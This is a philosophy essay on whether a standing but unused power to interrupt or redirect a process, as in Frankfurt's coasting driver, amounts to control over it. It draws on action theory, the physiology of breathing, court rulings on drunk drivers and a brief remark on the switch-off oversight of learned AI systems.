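# Whether an Unexercised Capacity to Interrupt a Process Amounts to Control over It

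## The question and the coasting driver

The philosophy of action asks what separates the things people do from the things that merely happen to them. Many philosophers answer that people control what they do. A person who raises her arm controls its movement, while a person whose arm jerks in a spasm does not. On one proposal about what control is, a person controls a process if she could step in and change it, even if she never does. The standard example comes from Harry Frankfurt's *The Problem of Action* (1978).

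A car rolls downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, and so never brakes, accelerates or turns the wheel. Frankfurt held that the car's movement is still under the driver's guidance. He used "guidance" for the relation between an agent and a movement the agent stands ready to correct. In the passage that the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci quotes in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Frankfurt's reason is that the driver "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so more or less effectively. Di Nucci concludes that one can be "in control of x without having to be actively controlling it".

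Frankfurt used the car as an analogy for bodily movement, where the mechanisms that would correct a movement may also have nothing to correct. Later writers have studied the driver for her own sake and made the example more precise. In *Agentially Controlled Action*, which rejects Frankfurt's explanation, she decides not to intervene, and any touch on the pedals or wheel would have made her less likely to arrive. So if she has control, small helpful movements of her hands or feet can't explain it.

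Does the driver's unused ability to brake or steer give her control over the car's motion? The general question is whether a person controls a process if she has the power to stop or redirect it throughout (a *standing power*) but never uses that power. On the *capacity view*, having the power is enough. On the *causal control view*, an agent controls a process only by doing something as it unfolds, such as attending, deciding or correcting. Its supporters can still agree that the driver controls her car, provided she is watching the road. Frankfurt's description suggests that she is, since it is hard to be satisfied with a speed one has not noticed, but he does not make watching the road a condition of control. Much of the dispute is therefore about why she controls the car, if she does.

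### Having a power and using it

A woman who speaks Portuguese still has the capacity to speak it while she sleeps, and she exercises that capacity when she orders lunch in Portuguese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry makes the same distinction, defining an agent as a being with the capacity to act and agency as the exercise of that capacity.

Joshua Shepherd, in *The Contours of Control*, applies the distinction to control. On his account, an agent exercises control when she causes her behaviour to match the plan in her intention. How much control she possesses depends on how reliably she could do that as circumstances vary. His example is Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who shuts his eyes, swings and hits a home run. Frankie did what he intended, but he would very probably have missed if the ball had come in an inch higher. To measure the control an agent possesses,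 Shepherd fixes an intention and a standard for how closely the result must match it. He then considers a large and well-chosen set of circumstances in which the agent has that intention and tries to carry it out. Her degree of control is the proportion of those circumstances in which she reaches the standard. A darts player who aims at the bullseye a hundred times might hit it 11 times, land within an inch 46 times and within five inches 82 times, and each figure measures his control by a different standard.

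The coasting driver can therefore have real control, to some degree, even though nothing on the actual hill calls for it. The degree depends on how often she would reach the bottom safely if she met a gust of wind, a patch of ice or a dog in the road. But even if she almost always would, that leaves open whether she controlled this particular descent, on which none of those things happened.

Shepherd's measure also covers only cases in which the agent tries, and a driver might be able to brake but unwilling to. *Readiness* here means a standing power together with a disposition to use it when the process goes wrong. A driver can have one without the other, as in the philosopher Alfred Mele's two variants of Frankfurt's case, which Carter (2023) recounts in a student paper, *The Coast is Not Clear*. In the first, the driver has the power to brake but has resolved to keep coasting whatever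 happens. In the second, he is disposed to brake if necessary, but a mind-reading demon would paralyse him the moment he decided to. Carter doubts that the first driver entirely lacks the disposition, because he might still brake if he saw his family standing in the road.

Standing powers also differ in whether they let a person *interrupt* a process, which is to stop it, or *adjust* it, which is to change its course while it continues. Mele's *Passive Action* gives an example in which a person can do both. Members of a fraternity put the sleeping Peter on a sled and push him down a snowy hill. He wakes and sees that he could interrupt the ride by sliding off or turning sharply, or adjust it by grasping the handles and steering. He chooses to lie still and pretend to be asleep, ready to act if there is a log in the way, but there is no log. The difference matters because a person who can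 only interrupt a process must either let it continue as it is or end it.

Peter's position is close to the coasting driver's, except that he did not start the ride. Yet Mele describes him as "prepared to take control of the sled", which is natural only if Peter does not have control yet. Frankfurt describes a similar readiness but counts the car as already under the driver's guidance. Ordinary English seems to allow both descriptions, so appeals to what we would say are unlikely to help much.

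### Action, bodily behaviour and feedback

*Agentially Controlled Action* distinguishes what an agent does, as when she writes a play, from *mere behaviour*, which her body produces without her, as when she digests lunch. The verb "do" doesn't reliably mark this difference. Coughing, blinking and blushing are things people do in some thin sense, but, as an older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action points out, people are usually passive throughout.

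Mere behaviour can still be under a kind of control. The simplest model is a *feedback loop*, such as a household thermostat. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and the thermostat compares the reading with a target, say 20 degrees. If the room is too cold, an effector, here the boiler, comes on, and the sensor registers the result, which closes the loop. The human body contains many such loops. Pupils, for example, widen as the light fades without anyone deciding that they should. Frankfurt allowed for this by distinguishing movements that the agent guides from movements guided by some mechanism in her that is not to be identified with her. Finding a feedback loop therefore shows that something regulates the process, but not that the person does.

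The loop also makes the driver's idleness easier to describe. When a room is already at 20 degrees, the boiler is off, but the sensor and the comparison are still working. If the sensor breaks, the boiler also stays off, and while the room keeps its temperature, nobody could tell the two cases apart by looking at the boiler. In Frankfurt's story, the driver's effectors, her hands and feet, are idle, but her eyes and judgement may or may not be. A person who carries out this part of the loop is *monitoring*, which means actually gathering information about a process to tell whether intervention is needed. So "she does nothing" can describe a woman who checks her speed every second and finds it right, or one who is thinking about something else.

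### Four meanings of "she controls it"

Some of the disagreement about the driver may come from people using one phrase for several things. There are at least four.

- *The process is her doing.* It belongs among the things she brings about, as opposed to the things she lets happen.
- *Her presence explains its course.* The process goes as it does partly because she is there.
- *She can secure the outcome.* Across a good range of circumstances, the process would end as she wants it to if she tried.
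- *She is answerable for it.* Others may properly ask her to justify how it went, and blame or punish her if it went badly.

The coasting driver can secure the outcome, and most people would hold her answerable if she rolled into a cyclist she could have avoided. It is less clear that the descent is her doing. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett compares two cases. In one, an agent pushes a vehicle that stands unbraked on a slope above a cliff. In the other, the vehicle is already rolling, and the agent could put a rock in its path but does not. Bennett takes it as uncontroversial that the first agent makes the vehicle go over the cliff and the second allows it to. The coasting driver resembles the first agent if the story begins when she released the brake at the top of the hill, and the second if it begins halfway down.

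On a straight and quiet road, the car might well have followed the same course with nobody in it. But the driver's presence does explain why its safe arrival was no accident, since she would have dealt with a gust or a dog if there had been one. The two views disagree, among other things, about whether that counts as explaining what actually happened.

Suppose a passenger sits beside the driver, within reach of the handbrake. She can stop the car, at least at moderate speeds, but she cannot steer it to the bottom. The descent is not her doing, and although her weight makes the car roll slightly faster, nobody would call that control. While the driver is alert, hardly anyone would hold her responsible for the car's speed. If the driver falls asleep and the passenger notices, she becomes answerable for leaving the handbrake alone, even though her power to use it has not changed.

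The case changes again if the driver is asleep, slumped so that her arms hold the wheel straight. Her presence now explains the car's course better than it did when she was awake, but she secures nothing while she sleeps. She may well still be answerable, for having set out exhausted. Whether she still has the power to brake depends on whether we hold her sleep fixed. If we do, her success rate is zero, but it could be high if we allow that she might wake. Shepherd recognizes the general difficulty when he requires that the agent's powers be fixed "in some principled way", but the principle is not obvious in this case.

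Courts have had to choose one. In December 2004 a New Mexico police officer found a man drunk and asleep or passed out at the wheel of a parked car, with the keys on the passenger seat. Prosecutors charged him, and had to show that he was in "actual physical control" of the vehicle. A district court held that he was, because he was in the driver's seat with the keys in reach, and that it did not matter whether he was conscious. The state's supreme court reversed the decision. Justice Edward Chávez (2010), writing for the court in *State v. Sims*, said the prosecution had to prove that the man was "actually, not just potentially, exercising control", with a general intent to drive, and that it was speculation whether he would have woken and driven off. The New Mexico Supreme Court's model jury instruction, *UJI 14-4512 NMRA* (2025), still follows this approach. It directs jurors to consider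 whether the defendant was using the vehicle as stationary shelter or endangered the public by exercising actual control over it. By contrast, under a 2009 Florida model instruction in *In re Standard Jury Instructions in Criminal Cases*, a defendant has actual physical control if he is in or on the vehicle and capable of operating it, whether or not he is operating it at the time.

The British Parliament has legislated for someone much closer to the coasting driver. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the "user-in-charge" of a self-driving car is a person who is in the vehicle and "in position to exercise control" of it, "but is not controlling it". With some exceptions, the Act relieves that person of criminal liability for the way the car is driven. Under section 1, a car travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the car or its surroundings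 with a view to immediate intervention. Because these conditions are separate, the equipment could count as controlling a car even while a person watches it, ready to step in.

These are decisions about whom to punish, and Chávez was interpreting a statute on drunk driving, so they are weak evidence about what control is. But they show that people can agree on what a person was able to do and still disagree about whether he was in control. In Florida, the ability to operate a car is enough to make a person in it legally responsible, whereas in Britain the user-in-charge has a similar ability but largely escapes liability for the driving.

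### Systems whose makers did not write their behaviour

The same question arises for a *learned AI system*, meaning one whose behaviour comes from parameters (often many billions of numbers) set by training, not from rules written by its makers. Training repeatedly runs the system on examples or tasks, scores the results, and changes the parameters slightly to improve the score. The makers choose the data, the scoring and the general design. Unlike the designer of a thermostat, they do not specify what the system will do in a given situation, and they often cannot predict it by inspecting the parameters. If controlling such a system meant having specified its behaviour, its makers would have rather little control. They can usually switch it off while it runs on their own machines, but most of the time they leave it running, and they may or may not be watching what it does.

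## Accounts on which readiness to intervene is enough

### The climber who lets go by accident

Frankfurt uses the example of the driver to argue against the causal theory of action, whose best-known version comes from Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). On Davidson's theory, as Di Nucci sets it out, a person does something intentionally only if two mental states together cause it: a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, such as a desire, an urge, a moral principle or even a prejudice, and a belief that what she is doing is an action of that kind. When a woman flips a switch to light a room, for example, her desire to light it and her belief that flipping the switch will do so cause her finger to move, whereas a hiccup has no such cause.

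Davidson offered this only as a necessary condition, and in 1973 he described a case that shows why it isn't sufficient. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. This want and belief "so unnerve him as to cause him to loosen his hold". The right mental states cause the movement they would justify, yet he drops the man by accident.

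Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. In the climber's case the deviation occurs between his mind and his fingers, but it can also occur later. A gunman shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample her to death. His desire to kill her led to her death, but he hardly killed her intentionally.

Defenders of the causal theory have tried to specify which causal chains are the right ones. In 1994, Alfred Mele and Paul Moser proposed that the agent must also follow the plan contained in the intention, which the gunman did not do, since the gunman's plan did not involve pigs. Di Nucci replies that for any plan, one can devise a new accident that still fits it. Suppose the plan is to kill the victim by hitting her in the chest. The bullet hits her chest, but a bulletproof vest stops it and the impact knocks her onto a knife. If the plan also specifies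 that the bullet itself must kill her, one can devise another accident that meets this condition. Adding conditions to exclude each new accident soon makes the plan more detailed than anything a real gunman has in mind.

Markus Schlosser tried another repair, arguing that the mental states must cause the movement in virtue of their content, and that the climber's nervousness breaks the connection because it has no content. Di Nucci answers that the content still matters, because an intention to drop a man frightens a decent person, whereas an intention to have a drink after the climb does not. This answer seems weaker. If the climber had been planning to cut the rope with a knife, the same horror could have loosened his grip, so it is partly luck that his fingers did what he had in mind.

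The causal theory may therefore survive these cases, but Di Nucci's explanation of them is plausible whether or not it does. We hesitate to call either death intentional, seemingly because the climber does not control his fingers and the gunman does not control the pigs. Frankfurt also objected that causal theorists look for the difference between an action and a mere happening in events that are over by the time the person moves. As Carter reports, Frankfurt thought this gave the wrong account of how people know that they are acting. A woman raising her arm seems to know it from what is happening now, without working out what set the arm in motion.

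### Which power, and over what?

Frankfurt's alternative starts with *purposive* movement. A movement is purposive if something would adjust its course to compensate for interference, and if what explains the interference does not also explain the adjustment. The second condition presumably excludes a marble that rolls back when nudged in a bowl, since no separate mechanism responds to the nudge. The dilation of a person's pupils meets both conditions, so Frankfurt adds that in action the adjustment must come from the person's own guidance. But no adjustment has to occur. In a passage quoted in *Agentially Controlled Action*, he writes that behaviour is purposive "because it would be affected by certain causes" if its success were in danger.

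Frankfurt's two conditions are being prepared to intervene and being in a position to do so. The climber fails the second, because he can't tighten his grip once his hand starts to shake, even if he is willing to.

Suppose, though, that the shaking had been milder, and that he had noticed he could still hold on but let the rope slide anyway. A capacity theorist would probably say that letting go then became his action, even though fear started it. Baril (2020), in *A Non-Causal Account of Agential Control*, reaches a similar conclusion about Peter, the student on the sled. Halfway down, Peter sees a child in his path, knows that he could turn, and lies still. Baril holds that Peter has performed an action, and that it would be disingenuous of him to say he merely let his body hit the child. That would be disingenuous, but perhaps only because Peter is to blame for what he allowed. Jonathan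 Bennett's example of the two vehicles on the slope suggests that a person can be answerable for an outcome without having made it happen.

Di Nucci gives a theoretical reason for thinking that a power the agent doesn't exercise can explain control. If we explain action in terms of control, and then explain control as something the agent does, the explanation is circular. So we need a form of control that does not consist in doing anything. This is a reason to look for such a form, but not a strong one, because an account of control could appeal to activity inside the agent, such as comparing what she sees with what she wants, without presupposing action. A thermostat, for example, is active all day without performing any actions.

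Later capacity theorists keep Frankfurt's general idea but change the power the agent must have. In *Agentially Controlled Action*, which surveys these accounts in order to reject them, the Frankfurtian condition is that the agent can intervene to make success more likely whenever it is threatened. This drops Frankfurt's requirement that she be prepared to intervene. Di Nucci also describes guidance as a matter of "the agent being able to make those adjustments". Without the requirement, a driver who could brake but never would can count as in control of the car.

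Zhu, in *Passive action and causalism* (2004), follows Frankfurt and extends the approach to what he calls passive action, which he explains through emotional behaviour. In a passage quoted in *Agentially Controlled Action*, he describes action as a guiding and controlling relation between an agent and her bodily movements. He explains that relation by underlying structures and the functions they support, to avoid appealing to mysterious "causal powers" that belong to the agent as a whole. Roughly, a person guides her arm because she has the structures for guiding it, whether or not they are doing anything at the moment.

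Helen Steward (2012) argues that acting at all, not just acting freely, is incompatible with determinism. Her central notion is that an agent *settles* whether a movement occurs. A woman who is dancing does not supervise every movement, and some of her movements may not be the ones she would have liked. On Steward's view they still count as her own moving, because throughout the dance she has a capacity to prevent, stop, reverse or otherwise alter them, and they could have come under her direct supervision "at any instant".

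Levy (2013) leaves intentional action undefined and uses it to explain less deliberate activities, such as walking absent-mindedly or brushing one's teeth. On his definition, something a person is doing at a given time is an action if and only if she then has both the capacity and the opportunity to intentionally stop the bodily movements involved and to intentionally continue them. Taken literally, this does not cover the coasting driver, who may be making no bodily movements, so one has to extend the definition to the movements of her car.

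Once extended, it gives a surprising result for the passenger who can reach the handbrake. She can stop the car or leave it rolling, and Levy's condition seems to require no more than that for her to control the descent. She would not control it on Frankfurt's condition, at least if success means reaching the bottom, because pulling the handbrake never makes that more likely. If success only means avoiding a crash, she comes closer to meeting the condition. Frankfurt's condition therefore requires a power to adjust a process, while a power to interrupt it is enough for Levy's. Steward's list of powers includes both kinds, though she does not seem to require them all.

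Di Nucci's own proposal concerns the narrower class of intentional actions and adds a condition about knowledge. He imagines a man who calls back an unfamiliar number on his phone and reaches a friend, who was given the number only the day before. In a second version, the man recognizes the number. His finger movements may be identical in both versions, but he calls his friend intentionally only in the second. *Agentially Controlled Action* therefore requires a power to intervene, together with a reasonable expectation that the agent knows, or could find out, what she is doing under the relevant description. This is still weaker than requiring her to monitor the action. A daydreaming driver satisfies the condition even if she never glances at the dial, because she could find out how fast she is going by doing so.

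Baril's idea of *standby control* comes closest to what "readiness" means here. He distinguishes three people who might control a rolling car. One pushes it from the top of the hill, another sits inside and corrects its course, and a third sits inside, content with how it moves and able to correct it. The third has standby control, a disposition to intervene if something interferes. Baril adds that the power must be direct, since otherwise people would control their heart rates, which they can raise by running and lower by meditating. By that test the driver does not directly control the car either, because she can slow it only by pressing a pedal, so Baril suggests that we might treat the car as an extension of her body.

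Whether someone can intervene directly matters for deciding which bodily movements are actions, but much less for deciding whether she controls a process outside her body, since people nearly always stop trains and production lines by doing something else first. Most capacity views were developed to explain which movements are actions, and even if they succeed at that, they may not explain control over outside processes.

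### The argument from the coasting driver

One can set out Frankfurt's case as an argument.

1. While the car coasts, the driver controls its movement.
2. While the car coasts, she does nothing that affects its movement.
3. So a person can control a process without affecting it as it unfolds.
4. What gives this driver control is that she is prepared to intervene and in a position to do so.
5. So being prepared and in a position to intervene is enough for control.

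Someone could reject premise 1 and say that the driver merely could take control, as Mele says of Peter. But suppose we grant it. Premise 2 is close to true by stipulation, and 3 follows from 1 and 2. The problem is premise 4, because the driver differs in at least two ways from someone with no control. She can brake and steer, and she is watching the road. *Agentially Controlled Action* attributes her control to the watching. She knows that there is no need to brake only because she is keeping track of the car's speed and direction. If she shut her eyes, or let her mind wander back to a heated argument at work, she would no longer be in control, although her ability to brake would be unchanged.

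Frankfurt's driver thus both watches the road and is able to intervene. Two further drivers separate these factors. One watches the road closely in a car whose brakes and steering have failed. Baril thinks she clearly has no control over the car, and it is hard to disagree. So watching alone is not enough, and control requires a power to intervene. The other driver has working brakes and is daydreaming. The capacity view implies that she is in control too, but intuitions about her are much less steady. Many people would say that she is *supposed* to be in control, or that she was lucky.

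A defender of Frankfurt can reply that the daydreamer cannot intervene effectively, because she would see the dog too late. On this view, readiness requires watching, at least for fast processes, and the daydreamer lacks control because she lacks the power to intervene effectively. This seems a good reply, but it makes the verdict depend on how quickly she would notice. If her passenger always shouted in time, or an alarm reliably got her attention, she would be ready after all, and the defender would have to accept that she controls the car while thinking about work.

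The argument still establishes step 3. Watching the road does not push the car, so even if the driver's control comes from watching, she controls the car's movement without affecting it. Defenders of the causal control view have to explain this. *Agentially Controlled Action* gives examples of attention and decision, which it counts as small exercises of causal control, but on this descent they change nothing about the car.

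### Does an intention keep the car rolling?

Mele accepts that the driver is acting but disputes the explanation. As Di Nucci and Baril report his argument in *Passive Action*, the driver, whom Mele calls Al, could hardly be satisfied with the car's speed and direction unless he wanted or intended something about how it moved. It is then natural to say that Al is coasting because he wants to, intends to, or has decided to, and to read this "because" as causal. Mele says that Al would not have coasted if he had not wanted, intended, or decided to. On this account, a standing intention sustains the coasting, so causalism can accommodate the case.

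Mele noticed a difficulty. If Al had not decided to coast, he might have been indifferent, and the car would have rolled on anyway. Mele compares this to a telephone call. Someone dials a friend's number, and if she had not, another caller would have dialled it at the same moment. Her call makes the phone ring, even though it would have rung without her.

Zhu argues that this defence of the causal theory fails. According to Di Nucci, Zhu first argues that explaining an action by what a person wants can give his reason without naming a cause. Zhu's second point, which Baril quotes, is about the claim that Al would not have coasted if he had not decided to. Zhu replies that this claim shows at most that the car kept coasting because Al had not decided to do otherwise, and that the absence of a decision is not a mental state. Zhu also objects, according to *Agentially Controlled Action*, that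 a standing intention might undermine the success of an action like Al's, presumably because a driver set on coasting may be slow to brake.

Di Nucci suggests that Al may intend only to get home, and may let the car coast because coasting doesn't get in the way of that. We can then make sense of what he does without attributing to him an intention to coast. Baril objects to the comparison with the telephone because the second caller does nothing in the actual case, whereas gravity pulls the car down the hill whether or not Al has decided anything. Al is more like a man who kicks a bridge at the moment an earthquake brings it down. If Al had not wanted to coast, he might have wanted to smoke a cigarette or text a friend, and the car would have kept rolling.

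These replies work well against the claim that Al's intention causes the *car* to roll. But Mele also wrote of Al's "allowing" the coasting to continue, and gravity does not explain why Al's feet stay off the pedals. Di Nucci borrows an argument from Carolina Sartorio about a bystander who decides not to save a drowning child. She holds that the bystander fails to jump in because he did not form an intention to jump, not because he formed an intention to stay where he was. The same might be true of Al. However, the two explanations may not compete, since someone who considers braking and decides against it may lack the intention to brake because of that decision.

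Mele may be right about Al's feet, but this would not show that an intention gives Al control of the car. If his brakes and steering had failed without his knowledge, he would not control the car, even though he could be just as content, have the same intention to coast, and keep his feet still for the same reason.

Mele also argued from his two variants of the case, the one with the paralysing demon and the one in which a reckless Al will coast whatever happens. He holds that Al coasts purposively in both, so neither being in a position to intervene nor being prepared to is necessary for action. The demon variant is especially awkward for Frankfurt because, as Carter points out, it has the same structure as Frankfurt's own well-known case of Black and Jones. Baril responds that the demon's victim is effectively paralysed already, and so is not acting. This overstates the paralysis, since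 Al can presumably still make other movements, but he is no more able to use the brakes than a paralysed man would be.

Perhaps, then, Al coasts on purpose but doesn't control the car, since it would hit any dog that ran into the road. If so, the demon is a problem for Frankfurt's theory of action but hardly a problem for the claim that control requires a power to intervene. And because Al isn't ready to intervene while the demon is watching him, the case doesn't threaten the claim that readiness is enough for control.

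### The sleeping driver and the unwilling driver

The capacity views form a rough order from weak to strong. The weakest requires only a bare ability, such as the ability to speak Portuguese, which a speaker keeps while she sleeps. A stronger view also requires an opportunity to use the ability now. The strongest requires readiness, which adds the disposition to use it. If the driver falls asleep, she meets only the weakest condition. If she is awake and able to brake but resolved not to, she meets all but the strongest.

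| What control requires | Sleeping driver | Unwilling driver |
|---|---|---|
| Bare ability | In control | In control |
| Ability with opportunity | Not in control, if opportunity includes being awake | In control |
| Readiness | Not in control | Not in control |

None of these philosophers explicitly defends the first row. It follows from the slogan that a person controls whatever she could intervene in, if the sense of "could" is left open. The sleeping driver could brake in the sense that she has learned how and her legs work. Zhu's formula carries a similar risk, because most of a person's structures for guiding movement remain in place during sleep, and he would have to say which of them must be active. Even if "could" is restricted to the present moment, people can take over their own breathing whenever they like, so the slogan would imply that they control it even while they breathe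 automatically.

Whether Levy's second condition excludes the sleeping driver depends on what counts as an opportunity to brake. If it means that the pedal works and nobody is holding her leg, she has one. Steward's wording is better here, since the driver's movements could not come under her direct supervision at this instant. Frankfurt's word "prepared" also excludes less than it appears to, since a man can be prepared to lend his brother money while he is asleep. Frankfurt's other condition, that the driver be in a position to intervene, rules her out.

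Baril says that a sleeping driver is not ready to intervene. But he also wants to count habits as actions, such as a man wiping his feet on the mat while thinking of something else. He therefore requires only that a person *would* endorse what she is doing if she became aware of it. The sleeping driver would very likely endorse the car's progress if she woke up, and she could then brake. To exclude her, Baril needs to require either that the power to intervene be present now or that the person be likely to notice trouble unaided, as the man wiping his feet would notice chewing gum on his shoe.

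The unwilling driver raises the opposite problem. Carter distinguishes a thin sense of being prepared, which is just being able to intervene, from a thick sense that also requires a desire or intention to do so if necessary. The reckless Al is prepared only in the thin sense, so he controls the car only if that sense is enough for control. The thin sense seems to give the better verdict here, because if Al ran down a cyclist, witnesses would probably say that he was in full control and chose not to brake. Shepherd's measure supports the same verdict, because it holds the agent's intention fixed, and a man who intends to coast whatever happens will usually succeed.

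A defender of readiness might answer that Al is ready in the relevant sense. Frankfurt's adjustments protect whatever the person is trying to do, and a man determined to coast would presumably push a passenger's hand away from the handbrake. Mele stipulates that Al has no conditional intention to intervene, but if that covers every kind of intervention, Al would not even steer round a pothole that would stop the car. It is then less clear that he controls anything. So if control requires a disposition, it is probably one to protect the driver's own aim. That disposition does not help a passenger who wants the car to stop for cyclists, because the passenger depends on what the driver is willing to do as much as on what the driver can do.

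## Breathing, attention and the case for ongoing guidance

Capacity theorists disagree about which power a person needs, but they all think she can control a process without using that power. One worry is that people have similar powers over much of what their bodies do without their involvement. Douskos (2013), in *Settling and bodily control*, raised this worry against Helen Steward's account of action, and Malte Hendrickx developed it into a general argument in *Agentially Controlled Action*, using breathing as his main example.

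1. A healthy person who is awake can intervene in her breathing. She can hold her breath, deepen it or speed it up.
2. While she leaves her breathing alone, it is not her action, and she does not control it.
3. So a power to intervene in a process is not enough to make the process her action, or to give her control of it.

Hendrickx thinks the same argument works for blinking, swallowing and keeping one's posture. Someone at a desk does all three for hours without noticing, and can take over any of them as soon as she thinks of it.

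### Passive and deliberate breathing

Passive breathing depends on a feedback loop, much like the thermostat's. Receptors near the aorta and carotid arteries and in the medulla oblongata, at the base of the brain, respond to changes in the blood, mainly in its carbon dioxide level. When that level is too high or too low, networks of neurons in the medulla and neighbouring pons change the depth and rhythm of breathing by driving the diaphragm and the muscles of the ribcage and abdomen. The brainstem and spinal cord can produce this breathing pattern without the rest of the brain.

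A deliberate breath uses the same muscles as an automatic one, and often the same information. After a run, a woman feels short of breath because receptors have registered a change, and she may respond by breathing slowly and deeply. According to Hendrickx's summary of the physiology, the main difference is where the commands come from. Deliberate breathing also recruits the motor cortex and the cerebellum, which take part in other voluntary movements, and the cortex is active throughout the breath. So she can keep inhaling until her lungs are full, or stop after a quick sniff.

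This makes passive breathing awkwardly similar to the coasting car. In both cases the process is going well by itself, and the person would notice and step in if it went badly. The similarity is not perfect, because the brainstem deals with much of the trouble on its own, as when runners pant without deciding to. But a woman who notices that she has been breathing shallowly at her desk can take a few deep breaths, which seems to satisfy Frankfurt's condition. She meets Levy's condition even more easily, since she can hold her breath and then let her breathing resume. Di Nucci's knowledge requirement does not exclude the case either, because people can easily find out that they are breathing.

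Premise 2 makes a claim about action and a claim about control, and the claim about action is safer. Di Nucci, Levy and Mele all treat passive breathing or blinking as standard examples of things that are not actions. The claim about control is less certain. If someone asks a singer whether she can control her breathing, she will say yes without considering whether she is controlling it at that moment. If someone asks whether she *is* controlling it, she may say no, or the question may prompt her to start controlling it.

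Hendrickx adds that on a capacity view, breathing would be a lifelong action, even for someone who never took a deliberate breath. After nearly drowning, people can temporarily lose the power to override their breathing, and it would be strange if the action paused only then. But this strangeness seems to concern action, not control. Nobody is puzzled that a driver whose brakes fail loses control of the car, even though it keeps rolling as before.

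### Can a capacity view exclude breathing?

Di Nucci and Levy both anticipated this kind of problem. Di Nucci replied in 2008 that we can't avoid blinking or breathing indefinitely, and Levy replied that our control over blinking is limited and unstable. If a person holds her breath for too long, a reflex forces her to breathe.

Hendrickx answers that many ordinary actions have limits too. Nobody can keep an arm raised indefinitely, because the muscles give out. The reflex does make breathing and blinking special, but some other passive movements don't have one. People can go for minutes without swallowing, with some effort and discomfort, and patients with phagophobia, a fear of swallowing that often follows a traumatic event, avoid it for long stretches. Hendrickx also thinks a determined person could manage her posture permanently, though doing so would make her miserable.

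"Permanently" is an exaggeration, since she would have to sleep, but his argument doesn't need the word. Levy's definition concerns what a person can do at a given time, and she can stop this breath now. She will lose that power in a minute or two, but this seems no more relevant than the fact that a driver's brakes will eventually wear out.

A more promising reply is that passive and deliberate breathing are different processes. When the woman takes a deep breath, perhaps she replaces what her brainstem is doing rather than adjusting it, as someone might get out of a taxi and drive her own car. Being able to switch cars would hardly give her control of the taxi. Hendrickx responds that the two kinds of breathing can share their goal and their information, so only their causes are left to tell them apart. He argues that capacity theorists cannot use this difference, because they set out to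 explain action without relying on the causes of a movement.

A more direct problem with the taxi comparison is that holding one's breath stops the brainstem's breathing and puts nothing in its place. A person can therefore interrupt her passive breathing, whether or not she can adjust it, and on Levy's view the power to stop and continue is all she needs.

Hendrickx's response also seems to overstate what Frankfurt gave up. Frankfurt held that a person can be acting whatever the *prior* causes of her movement, but he can still ask what is guiding it now. He already distinguished movements guided by the agent from those guided by some other mechanism in her, so he could say that such a mechanism, rather than the person, regulates passive breathing. The coasting car is different because gravity pulls it down the hill without correcting its course, and only the driver is in a position to correct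 it.

I think this is the capacity theorist's best reply, but it requires a large concession. A power to intervene would be enough for control only when nothing else was regulating the process, so we would have to find out what was regulating it before deciding whether the person was in control. The reply might also imply that a driver gives up control of her speed whenever she turns on the cruise control, which is at least debatable.

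Another proposal is that the person must be aware of her power to intervene. Hendrickx argues that this condition is too demanding if the person must actually have the power in mind. An experienced driver controls a gear change even though she is not usually thinking about what she would do if it went wrong. If the person only has to be able to bring the power to mind, people meet the condition for passive breathing as well.

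Both halves of the dilemma seem right, but they concern awareness of the power, and a capacity theorist could instead require awareness of the *process*. The woman at her desk is not keeping track of her breaths, while Frankfurt's driver is presumably keeping track of her speed. This requirement gives the right result for nearly all passive breathing. However, keeping track is an activity, so anyone who adopts the requirement no longer holds that an unused power is enough for control.

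### Steward's concession

Steward (2013), in *Responses*, accepted Douskos's objection. In her 2012 book she had counted absent-minded movements as actions because the person could bring them under direct control at a moment's notice. She agreed that this criterion also counts breathing as an action, and that no criterion would work if it were purely *modal*, meaning that it concerned only what could happen.

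Steward compares the hand tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease with absent-minded tapping along to music. In her earlier account, the difference was that the person tapping had the power to stop or change the rhythm. She now says that tapping and similar movements "are clearly being controlled already", even if the person does not realize that she is making them. A woman who fiddles with her jewellery makes quite precise finger movements rather than grasping at random, and she may dimly remember having done it when someone points it out. Steward suggests that such movements are *meant* in some sense that falls short of being intended, and that breathing and blinking are not meant even in this sense.

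She admitted that she could not yet explain this. Precision cannot be the whole answer, because the brainstem also regulates breathing precisely. Memory doesn't seem to be the answer either, since someone might fiddle with a necklace through a whole lecture and remember none of it.

Steward still treats the power to intervene as necessary for action, but she adds some form of ongoing control. A person must be able to refrain from what they are doing under at least some description of it. A dancer need not be able to produce at will the exact angle at which she holds her foot, but she must be able, for example, to stop flexing it. By the time Hendrickx criticized Steward's 2012 account a decade later, she had already given up the part he attacked.

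It is unclear whether one can build such an account by starting from full-blown intentional action and weakening it. Levy starts there, and Steward seems to as well, with the idea of something meant but not intended. According to the publisher's summary of Elisabeth Pacherie's *Agency* (2026), this starting point makes it hard to give a positive account of more elementary forms of agency. Pacherie looks instead for the minimal conditions that simple behaviour must meet to count as agency.

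### Attention, executive control and rapid decisions

Defenders of the causal control view think that a person controls a movement by attending and deciding while it unfolds. Hendrickx draws on the philosophers Wayne Wu, Denis Buehler and Chandra Sripada, who agree on this but differ on the details.

Wu starts from the many things a person could do at any moment. Someone can pick up a glass of water with either hand and with many different grips, and to act she has to select one. Attention makes the selection possible by connecting something she perceives with a particular response. Other ways of continuing remain open while her hand is moving, so she has to keep attending until she has finished. Wu concludes that attention is necessary for controlled action.

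Buehler thinks that attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for control, but that directing one's attention is one way of exercising it. He relies on a standard distinction in psychology. A loud yell *captures* a person's attention, whereas someone who studies a detail in a painting *directs* her attention in line with her goals. Buehler attributes this ability to the executive system, a set of processes that coordinate other processes in the brain. He counts this system's work as the person's own because it flexibly integrates the activities of the other systems in a way characteristic of agents. He doesn't count the brainstem's work as the person's own, because the system that regulates breathing does not integrate other systems in this way.

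Bianchi (2025), in *On Action and Integration*, turns this answer into a criterion. An action belongs to the whole person, not just one of her parts, when it results from her executive system integrating her other systems. The executive system holds information in working memory, suppresses distractions and activates the abilities that a task requires. When a person looks for a robin, for instance, the system keeps a representation of a robin active, recruits her ability to shift her eyes, and screens out irrelevant noises. Bianchi says that passive breathing, heartbeats and the knee reflex are not actions of the person because they do not involve this integration.

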